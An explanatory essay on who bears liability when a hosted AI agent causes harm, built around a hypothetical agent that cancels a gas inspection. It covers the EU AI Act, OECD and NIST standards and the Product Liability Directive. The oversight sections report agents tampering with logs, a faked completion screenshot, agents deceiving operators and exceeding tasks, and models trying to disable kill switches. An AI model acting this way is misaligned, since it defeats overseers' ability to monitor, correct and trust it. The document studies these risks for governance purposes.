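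For the letting agency, this suggests showing an employee the payslips and the rent before the score, or without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists similar measures: making the reviewer form an independent judgement first, requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, limiting workload, and auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. A general warning about automation bias might be the cheapest way to address that part of Article 14, but it does much less to change how the reviewer works.

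These experiments probably make human oversight of agents look better than it is. The participants were given a specific answer and knew they had to judge it. An employee who opens a log of 300 finished actions has to work out which ones to check.

### When there is too much to watch

In September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Chris Painter testified for METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports the warning that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

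*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports from the same testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in one cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. One person spending 30 seconds on each item would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to read them. A letting agency's agent produces far less, but the Irish firm may have thousands of customers.

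AI monitors can read at that speed, but they may not count as human oversight, since Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system. A monitor that wakes an employee when the agent tries to cancel a safety check would help a person supervise. One that allows or blocks actions by itself, without alerting anyone, might prevent more harm, but no person would be supervising unless someone could follow its decisions and overrule them.

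Monitors can also miss things or be deceived. Liu reports that some agents in OpenAI's evaluation tried to interfere with logs and hide how they had completed their tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research group Apollo Research, told the senators that one OpenAI model's reasoning was already partly unintelligible to humans the year before. He called training other models to interpret such reasoning a "very brittle solution".

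Reviewing an agent's work afterwards has the same weakness. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from secureainow, summarises 44 incidents documented by METR in which agents exceeded their tasks, deceived their operators, or both. In one, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was done, so an employee who checked only the screenshot would have approved the work.

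### The supervisor who takes the blame

These limits raise an objection to oversight duties themselves. If a person cannot realistically control the agent, naming them as its supervisor may only provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Suppose the Irish firm's instructions tell customers to have a competent employee check all activity, and the Lyon agency gives this job to a receptionist who has ten minutes a day for it and no power to change the agent's settings. After the poisoning, the firm could cite its instructions, and the agency could say it had assigned someone to check.

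Article 26 partly answers the objection, at least for high-risk systems. It puts the duty on the company, and a company that appoints someone without the necessary authority or support is itself in breach. But the Irish firm could still argue in a compensation case that the agency supervised badly. A fairer test would be what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls "tracing", which means finding a person who both understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. The receptionist meets neither condition.

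Limits on what the agent may do are a better answer for the night in Lyon, because they work while everyone is asleep. The builder could let the agent move inspections but not cancel them without approval, or keep deleted files for 30 days. Such limits make the agent less useful, and somebody has to think of the dangerous acts in advance, which is fairly easy for gas safety but harder for an agent that can use any website.

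Stop functions help less here, because the agent needed perhaps a second to cancel the inspection and nobody would have pressed a button in time. They are more useful against harm that continues or spreads. After agents from OpenAI's evaluation broke into another company's systems in July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Henrys) reports that the bill would let federal officials order a company to shut down a model that endangers lives or the economy. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' bill* reports that companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their models at short notice, and that models have already tried to disable such switches.

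Responsibility can also sit higher up, inside the company that builds the technology. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Commitment 8 concerns who manages systemic risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret it, identifies four responsibilities that a provider must define and allocate:

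- risk oversight, which means supervising how the company manages risk
- risk ownership, which means managing the risks themselves
- support and monitoring for the people who do so
- assurance, which means checking that the arrangements work

The company must describe this allocation in its safety framework. It must also promote a healthy risk culture and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, which the receptionist in Lyon never had.

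However, Commitment 8 would not have saved the boiler inspection. It covers only systemic risk, so it does not apply to the Irish firm's agent, though it might bind the US firm if that firm has signed the code. An equivalent rule for agent builders would have to make somebody at the Irish firm responsible for deciding which actions the agent may take without approval. That decision mattered more in Lyon than anything an employee could have done with the log the next morning.

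## What the voluntary OECD and NIST standards ask, and when they count in law

The AI Act has no rule on whether the Irish firm's agent may cancel a safety inspection without approval. Voluntary standards from the OECD and NIST come closer to covering this. A company can ignore them without penalty, but courts, legislators and customers sometimes refer to them, and the standards can then affect who has to pay.

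### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the organisation revised in 2023 and 2024, sets out five principles. They address "AI actors", a term that covers everyone with an active role in an AI system's life, including a business that only uses one. Several passages bear directly on hosted agents:

- On transparency, AI actors should provide "meaningful information", make people aware that they are dealing with AI, and enable anyone the system harms to "challenge its output".
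- On human override, there should be mechanisms so that systems that risk causing undue harm "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely".
- On traceability, AI actors should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions "to enable analysis of the AI system's outputs and responses to inquiry".
- On accountability, AI actors should be "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", based on their roles and the context.

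The 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles added the passage on overriding AI systems and a call for safeguards against risks from uses "outside of intended purpose". Such uses include an agent sold to manage diaries that starts scoring rental applicants, a case the AI Act's risk classes handle badly.

In the OECD's text, holding a company accountable means making it answer for how its system works, rather than making it pay, which is often the everyday meaning. The paragraphs on accountability cover traceability, risk management and cooperation between companies, and they do not mention a victim's loss or who should bear it. The Irish firm could therefore satisfy the principle by keeping perfect logs, answering all the tenant's questions and fixing the fault, without paying any of the 60,000 euros.

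An OECD recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding. The OECD expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out.

### Six steps of due diligence

The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which two OECD committees approved in January 2026, turns the principles into a procedure. Due diligence here means a company's continuing effort to find and deal with harm it might cause or be connected to. The last column of the table applies each step to the boiler case.

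| Step | What a company should do | What the Irish firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build responsible conduct into its policies and management | Make a senior manager responsible for what the agent may do alone |
| 2 | Identify and assess actual and possible harm | Find out that letting agencies keep gas safety checks in the calendars they connect |
| 3 | Stop, prevent or reduce the harm | Require approval before the agent cancels a safety check |
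| 4 | Track the results | Look for inspections that agents still cancel |
| 5 | Communicate what it has done | Warn customers and explain the new limit |
| 6 | Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, where appropriate | Offer the tenant compensation |

The guidance addresses three groups of companies. The first supplies inputs and includes data firms, investors, chip makers, computing providers and cloud services. The second designs, develops, deploys or operates AI systems, and would include the US firm and the Irish firm. The third consists of users, such as the Lyon agency. Under the guidance, small companies should also carry out due diligence, in proportion to their size and the severity of the harm.

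The cloud host therefore has a place in the OECD's scheme, although it has no role under the AI Act. The OECD expects a supplier to engage with customers whose AI work the supplier has flagged as high-risk, and to press them to act if necessary. It mentions restricting essential services, such as running servers, as a form of pressure. But the guidance describes these suppliers as supporting the *development* of AI, so it less clearly applies to a host that only runs a finished agent.

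Under the guidance, what a company should do about a harm depends on how it is connected to that harm. A company that causes harm should stop and provide a remedy. One that contributes substantially should end its contribution, remedy its share and press the others involved to act. A company linked to the harm only through a business relationship should use its influence, but need not provide the remedy itself.

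In one OECD example, a company sells software for monitoring workers to an employer with a record of unlawful union-busting, and the employer uses the results to dismiss organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it and the design lacked safeguards. If a university obtains the same software for a study and secretly monitors its own staff, the seller does not contribute, because it had no reason to expect that use.

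On that reasoning, the Irish firm probably contributed to the poisoning if it could have expected a letting agency's calendar to include safety checks. The US firm and the cloud host seem less closely connected to it. The guidance goes further than the principles by listing compensation among the possible remedies, alongside medical care and apologies. But it states that governments' recommendations to companies are "distinct from matters of legal liability and enforcement".

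Australia's government office for the OECD's business standards calls the guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management (AusNCP, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, is disappointed that the final text does not identify AI's many human and environmental risks (*New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). The OECD chose not to commit to a list of risks so that the guidance would stay current. That seems reasonable for agents, since few lists would have included a risk like a cancelled boiler inspection. But a company can follow all six steps and still overlook the risk that matters.

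### Describing systems and incidents

The OECD also publishes tools for describing AI systems and what goes wrong with them. Its 2022 classification framework uses 37 criteria in five groups: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. One criterion is how far the system acts without human involvement. An agent working overnight with nobody watching would be at the top level, "high-action autonomy". The label helps policymakers compare systems but, unlike the AI Act's risk classes, has no legal consequences.

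For incidents, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four existing sources and reduced them to 29. Only seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- the AI system's connection to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

Victims, companies and authorities can all use the form, so the tenant could fill it in. They can also report economic losses on it, such as the shop's 40,000 euros, although the OECD's definition of an AI incident does not clearly include lost income. The optional fields cover the system's autonomy, any interaction between several AI systems, and steps to reproduce the incident.

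The names of the system and the companies behind it are optional too. That makes sense for victims who do not know them and for researchers looking for patterns, but a report without them does little to help identify who is responsible. Perset and colleagues intend the framework to complement national reporting rules, and countries can make more of the fields mandatory.

### Public reports under the Hiroshima process

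In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies can report how they carry these out through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which opened in February 2025. A second version followed on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it covers agents and has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The US firm, the Irish firm and the Lyon agency could each file a report suited to its work.

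The OECD's public list contained 60 reports at the end of November 2026, 25 from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, because many had reported twice. These organisations included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a Korean school and the Paris transport operator RATP. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, including Amazon and Mistral AI, but neither of these two had a new report on the list.

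Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not check the reports before publishing them, so a report is good evidence of what a company claims to do but weak evidence that the company does it.

### Complaints to a National Contact Point

The due diligence guidance builds on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Each participating government runs a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies. The network covers 52 countries, according to ERI's *OECD Annual Report on National Contact Point Activity in 2025* (2026).

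Interested people and organisations from any country can complain to a Contact Point about a company that operates in or from its country (OECD, *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity*, 2026). The tenant in Lyon could therefore complain to the Irish or the French office about the Irish firm, even though the tenant has no contract with the firm and the agent is not high-risk. The shop's owner would have a weaker complaint, because the Guidelines cover subjects such as human rights, the environment and consumer interests, and a business's lost income does not clearly belong to any of them.

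The Contact Point makes an initial assessment, offers mediation and can issue recommendations. In Britain, it may also examine the complaint itself, and it publishes its decision, according to the UK NCP's *Procedures for complaints under the OECD Guidelines* (2011). Contact Points must handle complaints, but companies can choose whether to take part, according to OECD Watch's *Complaints* (2024). A Contact Point cannot order a company to attend mediation, compensate the tenant or change its agent.

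Publicity and mediation can still produce a settlement. The OECD reports that in 2025, Contact Points brought more companies to mediation than in previous years, but a smaller share of cases ended in agreement. Some offices were short of resources.

A 2020 complaint came close to involving AI. The Society for Threatened Peoples, a Swiss human rights group, complained to Switzerland's Contact Point about links between the bank UBS and Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. The complaint concerned a bank's connection to a technology company, so it offers little guidance on an agent that cancels an appointment.

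### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It organises a company's work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- Map: establish what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect.
- Measure: test the system and monitor its risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and respond to incidents.

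Under Manage, a company should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. A 2024 supplement, the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

The framework leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to the OECD's glossary, a company can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The Irish firm could document the chance that its agent will cancel a safety check, judge it small and accept the risk, even though the tenant would bear the consequences.

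NIST also gives less guidance on what to do after harm has happened. The OECD compared its six steps with other frameworks and listed matching NIST functions for the first five. It listed no matching NIST function or AI Act provision for the sixth, which covers remedies.

NIST published work on the hijacking of AI agents in January 2025. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST also proposed a project on how organisations can identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. A similar problem arose in Lyon, where connecting a calendar gave the agent power over every appointment in it. Neither the consultation nor the project proposal gives a court a standard to apply.

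### Evidence of reasonable care

A voluntary standard can matter in court even if no statute mentions it. In a fault claim, the tenant could cite NIST's framework as evidence that a careful company would have mapped the risk to gas safety. The Irish firm could cite its compliance with the framework as evidence that it was careful.

Neither argument settles the case, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not providing working radios, although most owners did not provide them. General standards are also easier to satisfy on paper than specific ones. A rule that agents must never cancel a gas inspection without approval would give the tenant a much stronger argument than a recommendation to manage risks. Neither the OECD nor the NIST framework contains such a rule.

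### Safe harbours in state law

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes a safe harbour, a provision that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The act bans a few intentional abuses, such as developing AI to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. It can also avoid liability if testing or outside feedback reveals the violation.

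The OECD's guidance might count as another recognised framework, although the act does not name it. The act refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so when NIST, a federal agency, revises the profile, it can change what a Texas company must do to qualify.

This protection would not help the Irish firm if a poisoned tenant in Texas sued it for carelessness or a defective product. The safe harbour applies only to violations of the act itself, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

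Other states have used standards differently. Colorado's 2024 AI act offered a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework and corrected their own violations, but the legislature replaced the act before it took effect. Montana requires a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and the policy must take account of NIST's framework or a comparable standard. Ohio went furthest in a 2018 law that gives businesses a defence to certain tort claims over a data breach if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's separate cybersecurity framework.

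An AI law that followed Ohio's model would give companies a strong reason to adopt NIST's framework. It could also leave the tenant to bear the whole loss whenever a company followed a sound procedure but made a bad decision.

### Contracts, public statements and definitions

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding between the companies that sign it. The OECD encourages companies to write due diligence requirements into their agreements with suppliers and customers. If the Irish firm promises the Lyon agency that it follows NIST's framework but fails to do so, the agency may have a claim for breach of contract. The tenant generally could not rely on that promise, because it was made to the agency.

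Public statements can also create legal risk in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. A firm could face a deception claim if it reports under the Hiroshima process that a person approves every risky action but its agents work unsupervised.

Parts of a voluntary standard can also become binding when legislators copy them. The OECD's procedure has influenced the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which does not yet apply and is aimed at very large companies. The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread much more widely. According to the OECD, the AI Act, NIST's framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention adopt it or stay close to it. California's AB 316 uses similar wording.

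When a law copies the OECD's definition of an AI system, the definition helps determine which software the law covers, but the OECD's principles remain non-binding. Under that definition, an AI system *infers* from its input how to produce an output. The Irish firm's agent does this when it reads a calendar and decides what to change. A simple script that deletes every appointment marked "provisional" probably does not. If such a script had removed the boiler inspection, the tenant would have suffered the same injury, but neither the AI Act nor AB 316 would apply.

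## Strict liability for defective software in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, lets the tenant in Lyon seek compensation without proving carelessness. It will cover products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, so it should cover an agent launched in January 2027, although France also has to write it into national law. The directive has no risk classes, so it doesn't matter that the agent's work on boilers probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk tier.

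The tenant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. This is harder when the product is an AI agent than when it is a simple appliance, although the directive eases the burden of proof somewhat.

### An agent on someone else's servers is a product

Article 4 of the new Product Liability Directive defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes software. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, companies could dispute whether software was a product. Under Recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on the customer's device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription, so companies can no longer argue that a hosted agent is only a service.

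The same recital treats the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as its manufacturer. A company is also a manufacturer if it has someone else build the product and sells it under its own name, or if it develops the product for its own use. The Lyon agency would therefore be a manufacturer if it had built its own agent. According to *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, a reseller that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people, though not for lost money.

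Information, such as media files, e-books and bare source code, is not a product (Recital 13). Cancelling an inspection is clearly something software does. But if an agent only tells the tenant, wrongly, that the boiler has passed its check, a court could treat that message either as information or as the harmful result of running defective software.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply without any commercial activity. If the Irish firm had built its agent on a model that a university supplied this way, the tenant could not sue the university, but the Irish firm would be liable for defects in the model.

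Services are also generally excluded, except for a "related service", a digital service connected to a product so that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Live traffic data for a navigation system is an example. A related service counts as a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control. Internet access never counts as a component.

The directive does not mention server rental, but an agent cannot run without servers, so the cloud host's service might fit the definition. Even then, the host would be liable only if its own service was defective and made the agent defective. A storage fault that corrupted the inspection calendar might qualify. In the Lyon case the servers worked properly, so the tenant has no such claim against the host.

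### Whom the tenant can sue

The Irish firm is the obvious defendant because it made the agent and is established in the EU. Article 8 adds other possible defendants, partly so that victims do not have to pursue a company on another continent.

| Possible defendant | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective |
| Maker of a component | Its component is defective, was built into or connected to the product within the manufacturer's control, and made the product defective |
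| Importer or authorised representative | The maker of the product or component is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and ships goods | The maker is outside the EU, and there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU |
| Distributor | The victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
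| Online marketplace | It fails in the same way, and it presented the sale so that an average consumer would think it, or a trader under its control, supplied the product |
| Company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service | As if it were the manufacturer |

This list suits physical goods better than hosted services. A fulfilment service provider must offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and a service that customers use by logging in needs none of these. It might also be hard to identify an importer if a US developer sold its agent directly to customers in Lyon.

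The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, except for some open-source providers. The Act does not make the representative responsible for paying compensation, but to count as a representative under the directive, a firm needs only a written mandate for "specified tasks". Read literally, the directive could make a small Brussels firm that agreed to hold a US company's paperwork owe damages for that company's defective model. Representatives will presumably ask for insurance or an indemnity.

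The letting agency is not on the list because it only uses the agent. Whether it has to pay for careless use depends on national fault law.

### Which losses count

Only people can be injured persons under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. Article 6 covers three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
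- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes

Property and data are treated differently when they are used for both work and personal purposes. If a defective program ruins a laptop used for both work and family life, the laptop is covered, but files on it that the owner uses even partly for work are not. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the data exclusion as covering only files used exclusively for work, but recital 22 also excludes files used partly for work.

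The tenant's photographs were private, so the 2,000 euros spent restoring them falls within Article 6. If a free backup had existed, there would have been no financial loss to compensate. The directive removes the old 500-euro threshold for property damage, as Legal 500 notes, and national law cannot cap the total. Compensation for pain and suffering is available only as far as national law provides it.

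Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination cannot support a claim on their own. The shop therefore cannot recover its 40,000 euros. Its claim would fail even if the missing delivery had spoiled stock in its fridges, because the stock was purely business property. The rejected applicant has no covered damage either, because being turned down for a flat, however unfairly, is not enough. A medically recognised psychological illness caused by the rejection might count.

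### The test for a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, the court must consider all the circumstances, and several of them matter for an agent:

- how the maker presents the product, and its instructions for use
- reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some kinds of misuse
- the effect of any ability to go on learning or gain new features after release
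- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, such as a calendar
- the particular needs of the people it is meant for
- mandatory safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity

Recital 32 covers products that learn. Because designers are expected to prevent hazardous behaviour, a manufacturer remains liable if it gives a product the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. The Irish firm therefore gains little by proving that it did not expect the cancellation. It might reply that the agent learned nothing after launch and that the unexpected behaviour came from the model's ordinary variability. That seems a weak answer, because this variability was part of the agent's design from the start.

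A manufacturer also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, according to recital 31. Telling customers in the terms that the agent makes mistakes would not free the Irish firm from liability, although a court does consider clear instructions when deciding whether a product is defective.

Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This could help victims of hosted software considerably, since customers of a hosted agent often run the same version. If a tenant in Munich had proved that the March version cancelled safety checks, the tenant in Lyon could argue that their letting agency had used a product from the same series. The Irish firm could reply that the versions differed, or that each customer's settings made its agent a different product.

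### Can a correct action be a defect?

Suppose the log contains no error. The agent detected that the boiler inspection clashed with a painter's visit, cancelled the inspection through the engineer's booking system, and recorded the change accurately. The Irish firm could argue that the product worked as designed.

Recital 30 ties defectiveness to safety, not to fitness for use, so an agent can complete its task perfectly and still be defective. Conversely, an agent that books every painter an hour late works badly, but it is probably not defective in this sense.

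The harder question is how much caution the public may expect. The answer probably depends on what the agency asked for:

- If an employee ordered the agent to cancel the inspection by name, the danger came mainly from the order. A calendar program is not defective because it deletes the entry its user selects.
- If the employee asked it to free up Tuesday, a court would have to decide whether software sold to letting agencies should recognise a gas safety check and ask first.
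- If nobody asked for anything, as in the Lyon example, the tenant has the strongest case. An agent that removes safety checks on its own initiative looks unsafe even if it removes them neatly.

The directive does not specify whether an agent should be compared with a careful clerk, other agents on the market, or something better than both. A competent clerk would probably have phoned the landlord before cancelling a gas check, and there seems little reason for the public to accept less from software sold to do the clerk's work. But software may catch clashes that a clerk would miss, and a court could weigh that in the firm's favour.

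The tenant also cannot prove a defect just by pointing to a rival agent that asks for approval. Under Article 7(3), neither a better product nor a later update is enough by itself to make a product defective. If the Irish firm adds an approval step the week after the poisoning, the change helps to show that such a step was possible, but it is not sufficient proof of a defect.

### Getting the evidence

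The tenant probably starts with a hospital report, a cancelled appointment and the name of the letting agency. Once the case is in court, Article 9 can help the tenant obtain much of the missing evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal.

In the boiler example, the tenant might make a plausible case with the engineer's cancellation notice, proof that the agency used the agent that night, and expert evidence that an inspection would have found the leak. The tenant could then ask for the agent's instructions, the record of its actions and reports of similar cancellations elsewhere. The firm may have to compile material it holds into a new document, and a judge can require it to present technical records in an understandable form.

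Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. The defendant can also demand evidence from the claimant, such as medical records, if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence.

A bigger gap is that the directive leaves it to national law whether third parties, such as companies the tenant has not sued, must disclose evidence. Germany's new statute lets courts order suppliers, software companies and market surveillance authorities to hand over evidence in cases to which they are not parties, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In Munich, a tenant who sues only the Irish firm might therefore obtain the US firm's record of the exchanges with its model. A third party may still refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption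 against the defendant.

Article 9 does not require companies to keep logs, so the Irish firm may have none left to disclose by the time the tenant sues.

### The presumptions and what triggers them

Article 10 keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but lets a court presume certain facts. The defendant can rebut every presumption.

| Trigger | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | Defect |
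| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes | Causation |
| The claimant faces excessive difficulty despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Defect, causation or both |

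The presumption for failing to disclose evidence would help if the Irish firm still had the logs and refused to hand them over. It probably doesn't cover logs that the firm had already routinely deleted, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the firm's disposal.

A breach of safety law is a more promising route in other cases. Under Recital 46, such breaches include a product's lack of legally required logging functions. But in March 2027 the AI Act does not require anyone in the Lyon example to provide those functions. Once the high-risk rules apply, missing logs could help a claimant, but only if the agent is high-risk and the safety rule is meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

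The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A cancelled appointment looks much more ordinary, and the Irish firm would argue that diary software is supposed to cancel appointments.

Technical complexity is therefore the tenant's best ground for a presumption of defect. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system works to show that a defect is difficult to prove. But the tenant still has to show that a defect is likely, and the software's complexity alone does not show this.

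The presumption of causation based on typical damage probably fails, because carbon monoxide poisoning is not the typical result of a fault in calendar software. The tenant has to prove that the engineer would have come, found the fault and fixed it in time. These questions do not depend on how a language model works, so a court might decide that a gas expert can answer them without any presumption.

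### Why the power to update removes a defence

Manufacturers of ordinary goods have long been able to answer some claims by arguing that the product was sound when it left the factory. A hosted provider can rarely use this defence because of three provisions.

1. Under Article 11(1)(c), a company is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, or arose afterwards.
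2. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect is due to software, a related service, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control.
3. Article 4(5) defines "manufacturer's control". It exists if the manufacturer can supply updates itself or through someone else, or if it supplies, authorises or consents to a component or a change.

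The Irish firm can change the agent at any time, so it keeps control for as long as it runs the service. It can be liable even if it never sent out a faulty update. Suppose the agent was harmless in January and became unsafe in March because the calendar software it works with had changed. The firm could have adapted the agent, so it cannot escape liability by proving that the January version was safe.

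Changes to the underlying model have the same effect. If the US firm retrains the model on 1 March and the agent then takes more risks, the Irish firm may be liable for a change it did not make or even know about, as long as it had agreed to accept whatever version the US firm supplied. A contract requiring advance notice of changes would help the Irish firm test the new version, but would not restore the defence.

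The Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a summary of the German bill, justifies this approach on the grounds that a manufacturer that keeps control through updates can still prevent defects after the product has left the production process. This reason is convincing for a hosted agent, because the subscriber usually cannot repair it. A drawback of the rule is that a company selling a program it cannot update has a better chance of using the defence, even though its customers may be less safe.

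Article 7 also provides that, if a manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, the defect test refers to the time when the product left that control. A hosted agent is still under the company's control, so a court would presumably judge it by the safety people could expect when it caused the harm, rather than at launch. Although the directive creates no duty to issue updates, a company that withholds one needed for safety cannot argue in its defence that the defect arose after release.

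### What remains of the undiscoverable defect

A company can also escape liability through the development risk defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the Irish firm could not escape liability merely by showing that its own engineers had never heard of the problem.

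For hosted software, recital 52 covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A defect that was undiscoverable in January could be known by March, after a conference paper or a few customer complaints. The manufacturer could then no longer rely on the defence that the defect was undiscoverable for harm done in March.

The Irish firm might argue that no test could have predicted this cancellation, because the agent can produce a practically unlimited number of action sequences. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how a court describes the defect. If the defect is this one cancellation, it may have been undiscoverable, but if it is the agent's freedom to cancel safety checks without approval, a builder could have found it by reading its own list of permissions. The second description seems better because it identifies what made the product unsafe.

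Member states may limit or exclude this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A state that introduces a new exception must confine it to specific categories of products and justify it in the public interest.

### When does a hosted service reach the market?

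The directive covers products "placed on the market or put into service" after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December but kept the old directive only for products supplied before that day, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union published the correction in May 2026.

Placing on the market means the first supply of a product in the EU. EU product law normally counts each item separately, so two identical ovens sold a month apart can fall under different rules. A hosted service has no separate items. On one reading, the service is a single product placed on the market once, at launch. On another, each new subscription is a new supply of a product, so customers who join after 8 December come under the new rules even if older customers do not.

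The second reading protects more victims and resembles the rule for ordinary goods. But it would give two tenants different rights even though the same agent, running the same code, cancelled both their inspections on the same night. The directive doesn't choose between the readings.

A substantially modified product counts as new under recital 39. Under recital 40, it counts as reaching the market when the modification happens, whether through an update or an AI system's continuous learning. If product safety law sets no threshold for substantial modification, Article 4(18) requires that the change alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also alter the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk.

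The table applies this to an agent that harms someone in March 2027.

| Launch | Change in February 2027 | Rules that probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Any or none | New directive |
| October 2026 | None, or a small repair | Old directive if the service is one product; perhaps the new one for customers who joined after 8 December |
| October 2026 | The agent gains the power to cancel appointments, which the first risk assessment did not foresee | New directive |
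| October 2026 | The same change, but the first risk assessment had foreseen it | Uncertain, as with a small repair |

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification "or update" after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. This is too broad for minor updates, which recital 58 of the directive distinguishes from substantial modifications. Under the test for substantial modification, a builder also benefits from having foreseen many changes in its first risk assessment. That assessment might keep an old service under the old rules, but it would also be useful evidence that the builder knew of the danger.

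The Irish firm launched its agent in January 2027, so the new directive covers the agent however it is interpreted. If the US firm released the underlying model in June 2026, it might argue that the old rules apply to its product, while the tenant would answer that the defective product is the agent. The directive doesn't settle this, but the Irish firm is liable for the defective component either way.

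### Is the model a component of the agent?

A component can be intangible, and Article 4(4) requires only that it be "integrated into, or inter-connected with" the product. The model fits the word "inter-connected" because it runs on the US firm's servers and the agent reaches it over the internet. Because the agent cannot choose its next action without the model, a court that saw access to the model as a service would probably class it as a related service, which is also a component.

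Recital 13 treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but does not mention providers of models, which the AI Act regulates separately. The US firm could argue that model providers are therefore not manufacturers, but this would probably fail because the same sentence covers any developer of software.

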